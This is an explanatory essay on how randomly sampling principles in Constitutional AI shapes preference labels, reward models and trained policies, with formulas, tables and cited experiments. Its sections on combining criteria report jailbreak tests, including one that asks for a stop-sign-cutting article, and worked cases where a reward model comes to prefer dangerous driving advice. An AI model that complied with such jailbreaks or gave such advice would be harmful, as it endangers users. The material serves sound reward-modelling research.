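Suppose two players each choose a mixture of responses, and a randomly drawn principle decides which player's response is better. No opponent can beat the maximal lottery on average in this game, so both players choosing it is a Nash equilibrium.

If one response beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always picks it. In the flatmate example, it would always give the lecture, not the friendly advice that the reward model ranks first. On the 10 to 6 split, it would always give the majority's response, so it does not preserve proportions either.

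The lottery randomises when the majorities form a cycle, as with the three replies to the poem, and its probabilities shift gradually as the cycle becomes uneven. Suppose six of 16 principles concern honesty, five kindness and five brevity, with the same rankings as before. Reply A then beats B by 11 to 5, B beats C by 11 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 6. Each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives A and C 37.5% of the time each and B 25%. A reward model would score A only about 0.08 above B and 0.17 above C, but a policy trained on those scores at $\beta = 100$ would give A more than 99.9% of the time.

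Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this contrast by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters, with no penalty for departing from the starting model. When the majority's favourite differed from the Borda winner, standard training almost always produced the Borda winner, and the lottery method almost always produced the majority's favourite. When majority preferences formed a cycle, standard training settled on one arbitrary colour, while the lottery method gave each colour about 33% of the time. The lottery method's training included an extra incentive to explore and a fixed share of random colours, which may have helped keep the mixture even. The experiment also used one-word answers, which are far simpler than real responses.

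For longer text, a single response is unlikely to beat every alternative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers can instead aim for a group of responses, such as several good summaries of the French Revolution, that each beat every response outside the group.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a practical way to approximate such an equilibrium. Instead of a reward model, they train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. This model can represent cyclic preferences, and in the ideal case its predictions do not depend on which other responses were common in the training data. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to compare responses, much like the feedback model in Constitutional AI.

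The method takes more computation than scoring one response at a time, because each update needs a second response to compare with the policy's own. Many algorithms for finding an equilibrium also require developers to store past versions of the policy and sample from them. Munos and colleagues avoid this storage by comparing the policy with a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes the usual penalty.

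The penalty, with weight $\tau$, changes that equilibrium by multiplying each response's starting probability by a factor that increases with its win rate against the policy divided by $\tau$. On the 10 to 6 split, the two responses' win rates differ by 0.125, so if they start equally likely, the odds of the majority's response become $e^{0.125/\tau}$. That response would appear 78% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost always at $\tau = 0.01$. Nash learning therefore amplifies a simple majority much as standard training does.

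Munos and colleagues tried several versions on a summarisation task, with a larger language model as judge. The judge preferred the best version to a standard reward-trained policy 59.8% of the time. A version that compared the policy only with the starting model won 14.8% of the time. The researchers did not fully tune the methods and wrote that they were not trying to show either approach was superior. The test measured quality, not how the policy handled disagreement.

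Maximal lotteries also have a theoretical advantage when preferences are strong, because their worst-case loss of average utility is then close to the smallest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, according to Halpern and colleagues. Exact copies of a response do not affect maximal lotteries, although near-copies can.

### When should an assistant's answers vary?

Variety is useful when several answers are acceptable and the principles disagree about taste. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of policies can stop a model from reusing a few high-scoring responses, which is especially valuable in creative work. For example, a writer who asks for five opinions on a poem probably wants them to differ.

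Xiao and colleagues give a different reason to preserve proportions. A restaurant chain might ask a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and the right decision could depend on whether customers' preferences split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But a single answer describing the split would help the chain more than a random draw from it.

For harmful requests, random variation would defeat the purpose of refusing. If an assistant complied 37.5% of the time, a user who asked five times would have a 90% chance of getting help at least once. Users with the same medical question could also get opposite advice purely by chance. Drawing one principle per conversation would stop the assistant from contradicting itself within that conversation, but a user could start another and might get a different answer.

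Strong optimisation makes a policy consistently favour the top-ranked answer, even when the ranking is wrong. For the sleeping-tablet question, the warning not to drive scored only about 0.03 above the dangerous advice. If both answers were equally likely before training, a policy trained at $\beta = 10$ would still give the dangerous advice 43% of the time, while one trained at $\beta = 1{,}000$ would almost never do so. Adding a third friendliness principle reversed the ranking, and the strongly optimised policy would then almost always tell the user to have a coffee and drive.

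An assistant can also reflect disagreement without choosing its answer at random. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several responses side by side or combine them into a statement that people with different views can accept. For the poem, the assistant could offer the writer a choice between a frank opinion and a gentler one.

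## What have experiments with blended reward models found?

The most direct evidence favours principle sampling. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that drawing from 16 principles gave a notably more robust reward model than using one principle for every label. They described this as a qualitative finding and gave no measurements. Other researchers have since measured the effects of mixing two criteria, several annotators or deliberate errors in the labels, with less encouraging results.

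### Sixteen principles or one

A feedback model may misread a principle in the same way on every pair. With a single principle, that error affects every harm label, and the reward model learns it as part of the goal. With 16, it affects about one label in 16, and the labels from the other principles counteract it. Sampling principles helps less with errors that the principles share. Because one feedback model judged every pair, a general bias toward long answers, for example, would affect the labels whichever principle was drawn.

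The comparison also depends on which single principle is the baseline. A reward model trained only on the request for a friendlier response would evaluate hacking advice poorly, and almost any mixture would beat it. Beating the best of the 16 principles would be a stricter test.

Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness scores against the number of principles, but only for the critique-and-revision stage, which produces no preference labels. A longer list of principles did not raise the scores of the revised responses. They believed that a longer list made the responses more varied, which would help later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure the variety.

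Later work suggests that adding more principles eventually stops helping much. Clifford and colleagues took pairs that already had preference labels and measured how often a majority vote among the principles matched the label, using lists of different lengths. Accuracy rose little beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it fell, because the longer lists included weaker principles that outvoted the better ones. Principle sampling has the same weakness because it gives every principle an equal share of the labels. Li and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing rules for each pair.

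Removing repetitive principles seems to have little effect on overall performance. *C3AI* (2025) compared a model trained on Anthropic's principles with one trained on a subset chosen to overlap less. Their overall scores were almost the same, 0.455 with the full list and 0.459 with the subset. Narrow principles may be less suited to random sampling than repetitive ones. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), which proposes training a separate reward model for each principle, argues that a principle in Constitutional AI has to be broad enough to cover most of what people want.

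The finished assistants are indirect evidence that contradictory labels did not ruin the reward model. Crowdworkers found them significantly less harmful than the supervised model they started from, and the assistants almost never gave evasive answers. But every part of the method contributed to these results, so we can't tell from them how much randomly sampling principles helped or hurt.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

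Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the feedback model answered without reasoning first. They suspected this was because the model's probabilities were well calibrated, and found them reasonably so on their evaluation questions. Soft labels may also have helped by keeping near-guesses under irrelevant principles from counting as full votes, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

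Later comparisons suggest that the value of soft labels depends on how accurate their probabilities are. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to AI judges' verdicts to rank chatbots. Calibrated probabilities worked better than hard verdicts at every amount of data, and the advantage was largest when data was scarce.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite result for reward models that score each step of a solution. Its soft labels were estimates based on eight attempts to complete the solution. Soft and hard labels did about equally well at first, but hard labels did much better after the data was filtered. Eight attempts give a crude estimate, and a correct step could get a label below 1 because a later step went wrong.

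Labels made after step-by-step reasoning are overconfident because the feedback model's reasoning usually includes its choice. Bai and colleagues found that clamping these labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 improved results slightly, and that clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6, the range they adopted, improved results further. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, the widest gap that clamped labels on a single pair can produce. The table shows the fitted gap for different splits of the 16 principles on a pair, assuming every original label is close to 0 or 1.

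| Split of the 16 principles | No clamping | Clamped to 0.2–0.8 | Clamped to 0.4–0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 to 6 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 13 to 3 | 1.47 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 16 to 0 | no limit | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Clamping does not change which response wins, because each principle still has an equal vote. It shrinks the score gap on a 10 to 6 split to about a fifth of its unclamped size. Clamping affects unanimous pairs the most, because unclamped labels would keep pushing their scores apart. With the tighter limits, a unanimous verdict produces a gap four times as wide as a 10 to 6 split does.

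The crowdworkers' helpfulness labels stayed hard, so the same reward model learned small reward gaps from the harm labels and potentially large ones from the helpfulness labels. The policy trained on clamped labels from step-by-step reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on ordinary soft labels, even though larger gaps from the helpfulness labels might be expected to favour helpfulness.

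Developers could also get soft labels by sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts. Bai and colleagues saw a small improvement on their evaluation questions from averaging five samples. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI and human feedback, reports that reasoning once generally helped, but averaging several samples made AI labels match human preferences less well.

Policies that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became harsh or repeated stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were. Mixed principles could encourage both habits, since the harm principles should favor condemnation and the friendliness principles should favor reassurance.

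The feedback model's own preferences may also be a cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of refusals on which human annotators disagreed. When only one refusal criticised the user's request or values, a language model judge preferred it 65% of the time and the other 25%.

### Reversed and random labels

A reward model that is not given the principle cannot distinguish a conflicting label from an error, so experiments with deliberately reversed labels give some idea of how much conflict it can tolerate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's 160,800 human-labelled training pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. The average score gap between the better and the worse response halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were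 reversed for one with 2 billion.

Accuracy fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels reversed, it dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed, the smaller model still picked the better response more than 61% of the time. Accuracy fell to chance at 50%. With hard labels, a 13 to 3 split among principles resembles a reversal rate of 19%, and a 10 to 6 split resembles 37.5%. Wu's results fit the theory that conflict narrows the gaps between scores long before it changes their order, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the narrowing.

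The same arithmetic explains what clamping does to hard labels. Reversing 40% of them at random gives an average label of 0.6, the value that the tighter clamp assigns directly. Clamping therefore has the same average effect on the scores as heavy label noise, without the random errors in individual labels.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their gap. Reversing the pairs with the widest gaps did little harm to the reward model, but reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed its ability to tell good responses from bad. The smaller model then changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the wide-gap reversal. Principles probably conflict most on close pairs, so sampling them could do similar harm. But the experiment overstates the likely damage, because Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs, while conflicting principles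 would reverse only some of them.

Noisy labels also made the scores depend more on response length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When labels about content cancel out, a weak but consistent bias can have more influence on the score.

Irrelevant principles may produce labels that are closer to random than to reversed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels in a training set with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Average accuracy was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.757 when half were random and 0.532 when all were random.

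A loss of similar size would be plausible with a list of principles as varied as the one Buyl and colleagues tested, if the feedback model guessed whenever a principle was irrelevant and its guesses became hard labels.

### Two criteria in one reward model

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested conflicting criteria by training three reward models on Anthropic's human-feedback dataset, all starting from the open model LLaMA-2-7B. One was trained on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both.

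At first the researchers used the original labels, but the combined model learned to infer the criterion from the kind of prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, so the labels also contained a good deal of disagreement that did not come from the difference in criteria.

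The test used 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each one, the researchers checked whether a safe response or a response in which the trick had worked scored higher. They also measured how often each reward model picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests.

| Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Picks the more helpful response |
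|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The combined model kept about four fifths of the helpfulness model's advantage over the harmlessness model, but lost nearly half of the harmlessness model's protection against jailbreaks. A jailbroken response does what the user asked, so it usually wins on helpfulness, and those wins count toward the combined score. The researchers did not train policies on these scores, so the 25.1% figure does not estimate how often a finished assistant would comply.

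*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both, in two model families. The mixed models did not consistently perform nearly as well as the specialised ones. However, the harmlessness-trained models did better than the helpfulness-trained ones on adversarial tests of helpfulness, where a response may look helpful but be imprecise. Two criteria can therefore conflict on some pairs and support each other on others.

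A single score can also lose criteria that the network has learned to recognise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, kept the body of a reward model fixed and trained a single scoring layer on 550,000 comparisons from mixed sources. They then extracted 100 alternative ways of scoring from the same comparisons. In the smaller of two models, the single score picked the more user-friendly response 50.6% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the best alternative. For humour, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%. The differences were smaller in the larger model, where the figures were 71.9% and 89.9% for user-friendliness and 89.3% and 95.2% for humour.

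These comparisons make the alternatives look better than they are, because Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 after seeing the results. Each criterion had only a little over 80 test pairs, so the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64%, but luck alone would not produce 96.4%.

### A distribution in place of a score

The reward models with which Siththaranjan and colleagues measured hidden context use a method called distributional preference learning. Each response gets a range of possible scores, which represents how its score might vary with the hidden criterion. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts

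$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over 10 evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons with no record of the criterion.

The extra output gives the model another way to account for inconsistent labels. A wide distribution brings the predicted probability closer to 50% even when the means are far apart. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together.

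The share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains is then

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

Suppose the means of different responses have a variance of 1. If the variance around each response's own mean averages 0.25, $r^2$ is 0.8. If conflicting criteria raise that average to 1, $r^2$ falls to 0.5.

In the mean-and-variance version, mixing the two criteria lowered $r^2$ to 0.53 on the relabelled data, where the model could not infer the criterion from the prompt. The categorical version gave 0.63 for helpfulness labels, 0.53 for harmlessness labels and 0.41 for the two combined. Mixed criteria in one version therefore gave the same value as a single criterion in the other. A developer testing a constitution this way would need a baseline from labels made under one principle, using the same version of the method.

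Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distribution to score responses cautiously, ranking them by the 0.01 quantile, the level that a response's score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, that is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. One of their jailbreaks asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. If the jailbroken article had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the article would rank higher by mean, but the refusal would rank higher by the 0.01 quantile (−1.33 versus −3.16).

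| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the jailbroken response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both models that learned distributions did worse than the standard model when responses were ranked by their mean reward, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. At best, it reduced failures from 47 to 25 of 187 prompts, while helpfulness accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. That failure rate, about 13%, is still well above the 3.7% of the model trained only on harmlessness.

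Fang and colleagues identify a theoretical weakness in the mean-and-variance version. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the size of the variance. This makes an individual variance hard to interpret. It does not undermine the results above, because the common factor cancels in $r^2$ and does not change a ranking by quantile.

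One remedy is to collect two more labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. In tests on four datasets with divided preferences, the method improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them.

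### From two criteria to sixteen principles

In the relabelled experiment, as in principle sampling, the reward model must give one score without being given the criterion. But the experiment's two criteria were close to opposites on jailbreaks, and each produced half of the labels. In principle sampling, most of the 16 principles should favour the safe response to a jailbreak, and perhaps only the two about a friendlier or more cordial manner would favour the other. The 25.1% failure rate is therefore probably higher than principle sampling would produce.

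Constitutional AI's mixture of AI harm labels and human helpfulness labels is more like the original dataset before the relabelling. A reward model trained on this mixture might still score responses incorrectly when a prompt disguises a harmful request as an ordinary one, as the stop-sign jailbreak does.

Disagreement among human annotators is in one respect a closer match to random sampling of principles, because nothing in a pair shows which annotator judged it. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each of more than 10,000 pairs. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of the MultiPref disagreements, about a fifth involved two differently worded refusals, where principles about harm and tone can also differ.

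The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual label. In theory, the predictions should be close to 50% on contested pairs and more confident on agreed ones. The models were less confident overall. On pairs where the MultiPref annotators agreed, the average predicted probability for the higher-scored response was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a model trained on majority votes. But the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and using narrow score gaps to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

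To narrow the score gaps only for pairs people would disagree about, a network has to recognise those pairs from their text, and these networks had not learned to do this. Constitutional AI had many more pairs but only one label for each. Its reward model may therefore have spread the effect of conflicting principles over all its scores, including those for pairs on which the principles agreed.

Zhang and colleagues also retested the mean-and-variance method. On MultiPref, its choices matched annotators' preferences only 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues had found no such loss in accuracy on their own data. Zhang and colleagues raised the method's accuracy to 66.4% by training on how strongly people preferred a response and by allowing the scores of similar responses to rise and fall together.

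Their version was also better at detecting disagreement. Given one contested and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it would identify the contested one about 62% of the time, compared with 55% for the original method. The original method assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent, which is also false under principle sampling because the same sampled principle is used to judge both responses.

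Cautious scoring would have a different effect with 16 principles than with two criteria. Suppose a response scores 0 under 15 principles and −4 under the sixteenth. Its mean is −0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.97, so a normal distribution puts its 0.01 quantile at about −2.5. The one low score then counts for much more than it does in the mean. But a response that scores 0 under 15 principles and +4 under the other would have a quantile of about −2.0, so it would rank below a response that scores 0 under all 16. The mean-and-variance version thus penalises one unusually high score almost as heavily as one unusually low score.

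A categorical model that learned the true distributions would treat the two cases differently. One principle in 16 makes up 6.25% of the distribution, so the 1% quantile would be −4 for the first response and 0 for the second. A low score under any one principle would then set the quantile, even if the feedback model had misread that principle.

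## What changes if each pair is judged against all the principles?

Judging every pair against all the principles removes the random sampling, but the developer must then decide how to combine the judgments. Averaging separate judgments trains the reward model toward the same preferences as random sampling, with less noise, while taking a majority vote trains it toward a different ranking. Putting all the principles into one prompt leaves the feedback model to weigh them without a written rule. Developers can also use only the principles that matter most for each pair, or replace the list with one broad principle.

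The table shows these procedures applied to the sleeping-tablet question. The warning not to drive gets a label of 0.982 under one harm principle and 0.269 under each of two friendliness principles.

| Procedure | Feedback-model calls per pair | Label for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one principle | 1 | 0.982 or 0.269, with an average of 0.507 |
| Average the verdicts | 3 | 0.507 |
| Take a majority vote | 3 | 0 |
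| Put all principles in one prompt | 1 | The feedback model's own judgement |
| Use the principle with the widest margin | 3, or fewer with a trained selector | 0.982 |
| Use one broad principle | 1 | The feedback model's own judgement |

### Averaging separate verdicts

Averaging the labels from all the principles removes the randomness of the draw without changing the expected training update, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. This helps most with unusual prompts, where the network has few similar pairs to average over. Suppose 10 of 16 principles favour a response and the labels are hard. If the dataset contains only four such pairs, random draws will give more labels to the response favoured by the other 6 principles 15% of the time and produce a tie 33% of the time, whereas the average label is always 0.625.

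Judging each pair against all the principles takes much more computation: about 2.9 million model calls for the 182,831 harm comparisons in the original method. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that averaging over all principles might produce better training data, but they left the idea to future work for this reason.

Developers could spend the same calls on more pairs instead. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the average label from one pair to another within a group of similar pairs, and $V_w$ the variance of the labels that different principles give to a single pair. With $n$ calls, the variance of the estimated average for the group is

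$$\frac{V_b+V_w}{n}\ \text{ with one random principle per pair,}\qquad \frac{16\,V_b}{n}\ \text{ with all 16 principles}$$

Judging each pair against all 16 principles removes $V_w$, but the same number of calls covers only a sixteenth as many pairs. This gives a better estimate than one randomly drawn principle per pair only if $V_b$ is less than $V_w/15$. For example, if 12 principles favour lectures on half of the pairs and 8 do on the other half, $V_b$ is 0.0156 and $V_w$ is 0.219, so the two methods are almost equally accurate. If the pairs differ more than that, drawing one principle per pair is more accurate.

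This comparison counts only the feedback model's calls. A new pair also needs a prompt and two responses, while another verdict on an existing pair needs only a few words of output. Developers with few good prompts therefore have more reason to collect several verdicts on each pair.

The calls have also become cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One decision model, Jev, judged 5,003 combinations of a response and a criterion for about 6 cents. Three inexpensive language models, judging one criterion at a time, cost 29 to 325 times as much. At the same prices per verdict, labelling all 182,831 pairs under all 16 principles would cost about $37 with Jev and between $1,100 and $12,000 with the language models. These estimates are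 rough, because a preference comparison includes two responses and the texts may be longer.

Averaging does not remove errors that the feedback model makes under every principle, and changing the feedback model may not remove them either. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at Jev's most confident errors, taking human judgements as correct. The language models repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

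### Taking a majority vote

A majority vote gives each pair a hard label for the response that most principles favour. In the Borda theorem, the average label $\bar q(y,z)$ then becomes $m(y,z)$, which is 1 if a majority prefers $y$ to $z$, 0 if a majority prefers $z$ and 1/2 for a tie. The reward model ranks responses by

$$C(y)=\sum_z w(z)\,m(y,z)$$

If the responses are equally common, this score depends only on how many head-to-head contests a response wins. Voting theorists call this Copeland's rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent alignment projects take majority votes before training and so discard the size of each majority as if it were noise.

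In the flatmate example with five principles, the lecture beats both the friendly advice and the prank by a majority, and the friendly advice beats the prank. The lecture therefore ranks first, whereas the advice ranked first with averaged labels.

Majority voting also makes first place independent of the mix of rivals when one response, $a$, beats every other by a majority. Its score is $1-w(a)/2$, since it wins every contest except the tie with itself. Any other response $b$ loses to $a$, so its score is at most $1-w(a)-w(b)/2$, which is lower whatever the shares are. Adding paraphrases of the prank could put the friendly advice ahead of the lecture under averaging, but not under majority voting. If no response beats all the others because the majorities form a cycle, the mix can still affect the winner. Because the labels are hard and consistent, training also needs the penalty on large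 scores.

The disadvantage of a majority vote is that a 9 to 7 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. If a developer rewords two principles and the split becomes 7 to 9, the majority label changes from 1 to 0, while the average of the 16 labels changes only from 0.56 to 0.44.

Majority voting also gives no extra weight to a serious objection. For the sleeping-tablet question, the two friendliness principles outvote the harm principle however large its margin, so the reward model learns to prefer the advice to have a coffee and drive. Rounding the average label would give the opposite result, because 0.507 rounds to 1, so a developer has to specify whether to count votes or round the average.

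A vote among a few randomly drawn principles falls between these procedures. The table shows the effect on a 10 to 6 split if the developer draws a new set of principles for each pair and uses the majority's verdict as a hard label. The last column is the gap that the reward model would learn from many similar pairs.

| Principles drawn per pair | Chance that the vote favours the minority's response | Fitted score gap |
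|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 30.4% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 24.2% | 1.14 |
| 9 | 12.1% | 1.99 |
| 16 | 0% | no limit |

Averaging the labels from the drawn principles would keep the gap at 0.51 in every row, whereas voting among more principles reduces noise but also exaggerates the majority's preference.

*Differential Voting* suggests a way to follow the majority without collecting extra verdicts. Developers would keep the random draws but replace the cross-entropy loss with

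$$L=-\,y\,s(\Delta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second, and $s$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at or before −1 and 1. The paper proves that the best gap for a single pair always favours the majority's response. Although it names the loss after Copeland, a very steep curve with a tiny penalty favours the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual verdicts, which is Kemeny's rule. Both rules put a response first if it beats every rival by a majority. The paper tests the loss only in synthetic experiments.

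*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that the standard training method respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Constitutional AI does collect one label per pair, but the label comes from a randomly drawn principle. The majority on each pair is therefore just that principle's verdict, which may differ from the verdict of all 16 principles.

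### Putting the whole constitution in one prompt

A developer can give the feedback model the full list of principles and ask which response is better overall. This takes only one call, and the label no longer depends on a randomly drawn principle that the reward model can't see. The reward model then learns how the feedback model weighs the principles.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the method of weighing principles matters. They used language models to infer lists of 30 principles from three preference datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena), then applied each list in several ways. In one, a language model read all the principles and chose a response. In the others, it judged the pair under each principle separately, and an explicit rule combined the verdicts.

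The researchers ran the test with six language models on each dataset. They reported reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which a procedure chose the response the dataset marks as preferred. They also reported how often the procedures agreed with one another, whether or not they matched the dataset.

| How the principles are combined | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with the language model judge, original | Agreement with the language model judge, refined |
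|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose different responses on 26.6% of pairs, roughly midway between perfect agreement and the 50% disagreement expected from random guessing. A developer who switched from one method to the other would change more than a quarter of the labels without editing the constitution.

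The judge and the majority vote chose different responses on 26.6% of pairs, and exactly one of them matched the dataset each time. Since the judge's accuracy was 3.8 points higher, only the judge matched the dataset on 15.2% of all pairs, and only the vote did on 11.4%. The judge was therefore right on about 57% of the disagreements. It added some useful information to the vote, but its errors on the other disagreements offset most of the gain in accuracy.

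The refined principles came from a procedure that discarded principles that rarely applied or often gave the wrong answer, and rewrote borderline ones using examples where they had failed. With these principles, the two methods disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, and the judge was right on only about 52% of those. Clifford and colleagues infer that part of the judge's original advantage came from compensating for weak principles. With better principles, a developer can use a transparent rule with little loss of accuracy.

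Some of the remaining disagreement may be inconsistency in the models, and a constitution written by developers could give different figures.

None of the explicit rules reproduced the judge's decisions. Decision trees tend to prioritize a few principles, because a small tree cannot represent an exact majority rule. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to compute the majority of $d$ principles, or 16,384 for 29 principles. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees and can come closer to counting, did about as well as the majority vote. The researchers conclude that the judge probably follows a more complex policy.

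People also find it hard to apply a whole list consistently. For *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hired 162 annotators to check an AI judge that compared responses under a set of principles. Depending on the test, an annotator agreed with the majority of the others on 52.2% to 73.0% of comparisons. The AI judge matched the human majority on 73.0% to 78.9%.

A judge can return several verdicts in one call. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations, gives a judge all the criteria for a question and has it answer yes or no on each. The score is the share of criteria that the response meets. A single call costs less than separate calls because the judge reads the conversation only once. The same format could return 16 verdicts on a pair of responses, which developers could then average by a written rule.

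Judging the principles together risks a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every verdict. For example, a feedback model that rated the lecture's tone poorly might also rate the lecture badly on harm. The 16 verdicts would then agree more than they should, and their average would hide a real conflict.

Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge nine sets of responses from seven benchmarks, one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric, or list of criteria, in one prompt. The format did not change the main findings about how decision models compare with language models, although the underlying figures varied. In both formats, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The judges still gave a separate verdict on each criterion when they saw the whole rubric, so the experiment does not test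 the larger change from separate verdicts to one overall choice.

Clifford and colleagues suggest that, before training, a developer could label the same pairs by two procedures, or with two feedback models, and inspect the pairs whose labels change. These pairs show where the constitution is too vague or does not specify how to weigh one principle against another.

### Choosing the principles that matter for each pair

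Judging each pair under a few relevant principles avoids guesses under irrelevant ones and takes less compute than using the whole list. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 safety rules that overlapped little, which they chose from 400 that GPT-4 wrote.

The language model Llama 3 70B judged whether a response followed each rule, answering "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The rating $\psi_i$ is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it runs from −1 to 1. With only "yes" and "no" as options, these probabilities fluctuated when a rule had nothing to do with the conversation. Adding "irrelevant" brought both close to zero in those cases.

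The method then selects the five rules with the highest values of

$$\bigl|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)\bigr|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

The first term is the difference between the two responses' ratings, and the second is larger for rules $u_i$ that are closer in meaning to the prompt $x$. Rating both responses under all 100 rules takes 200 ratings. To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, on 63,000 pairs to predict the five rules directly. Llama 3 then rated both responses under those five rules, and the response with the higher average rating got a hard label of 1.

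Keeping only the widest differences gives them more influence than averaging over the whole list would. Suppose a harm rule favours the warning about the sleeping tablet by 1.5, and nine rules about manner each favour the dangerous advice by 0.2. Summed over all ten rules, the dangerous advice wins by 0.3. Summed over the five widest differences, the warning wins by 0.7. But if the feedback model had misread the harm rule, that one mistake would outweigh the nine correct judgments.

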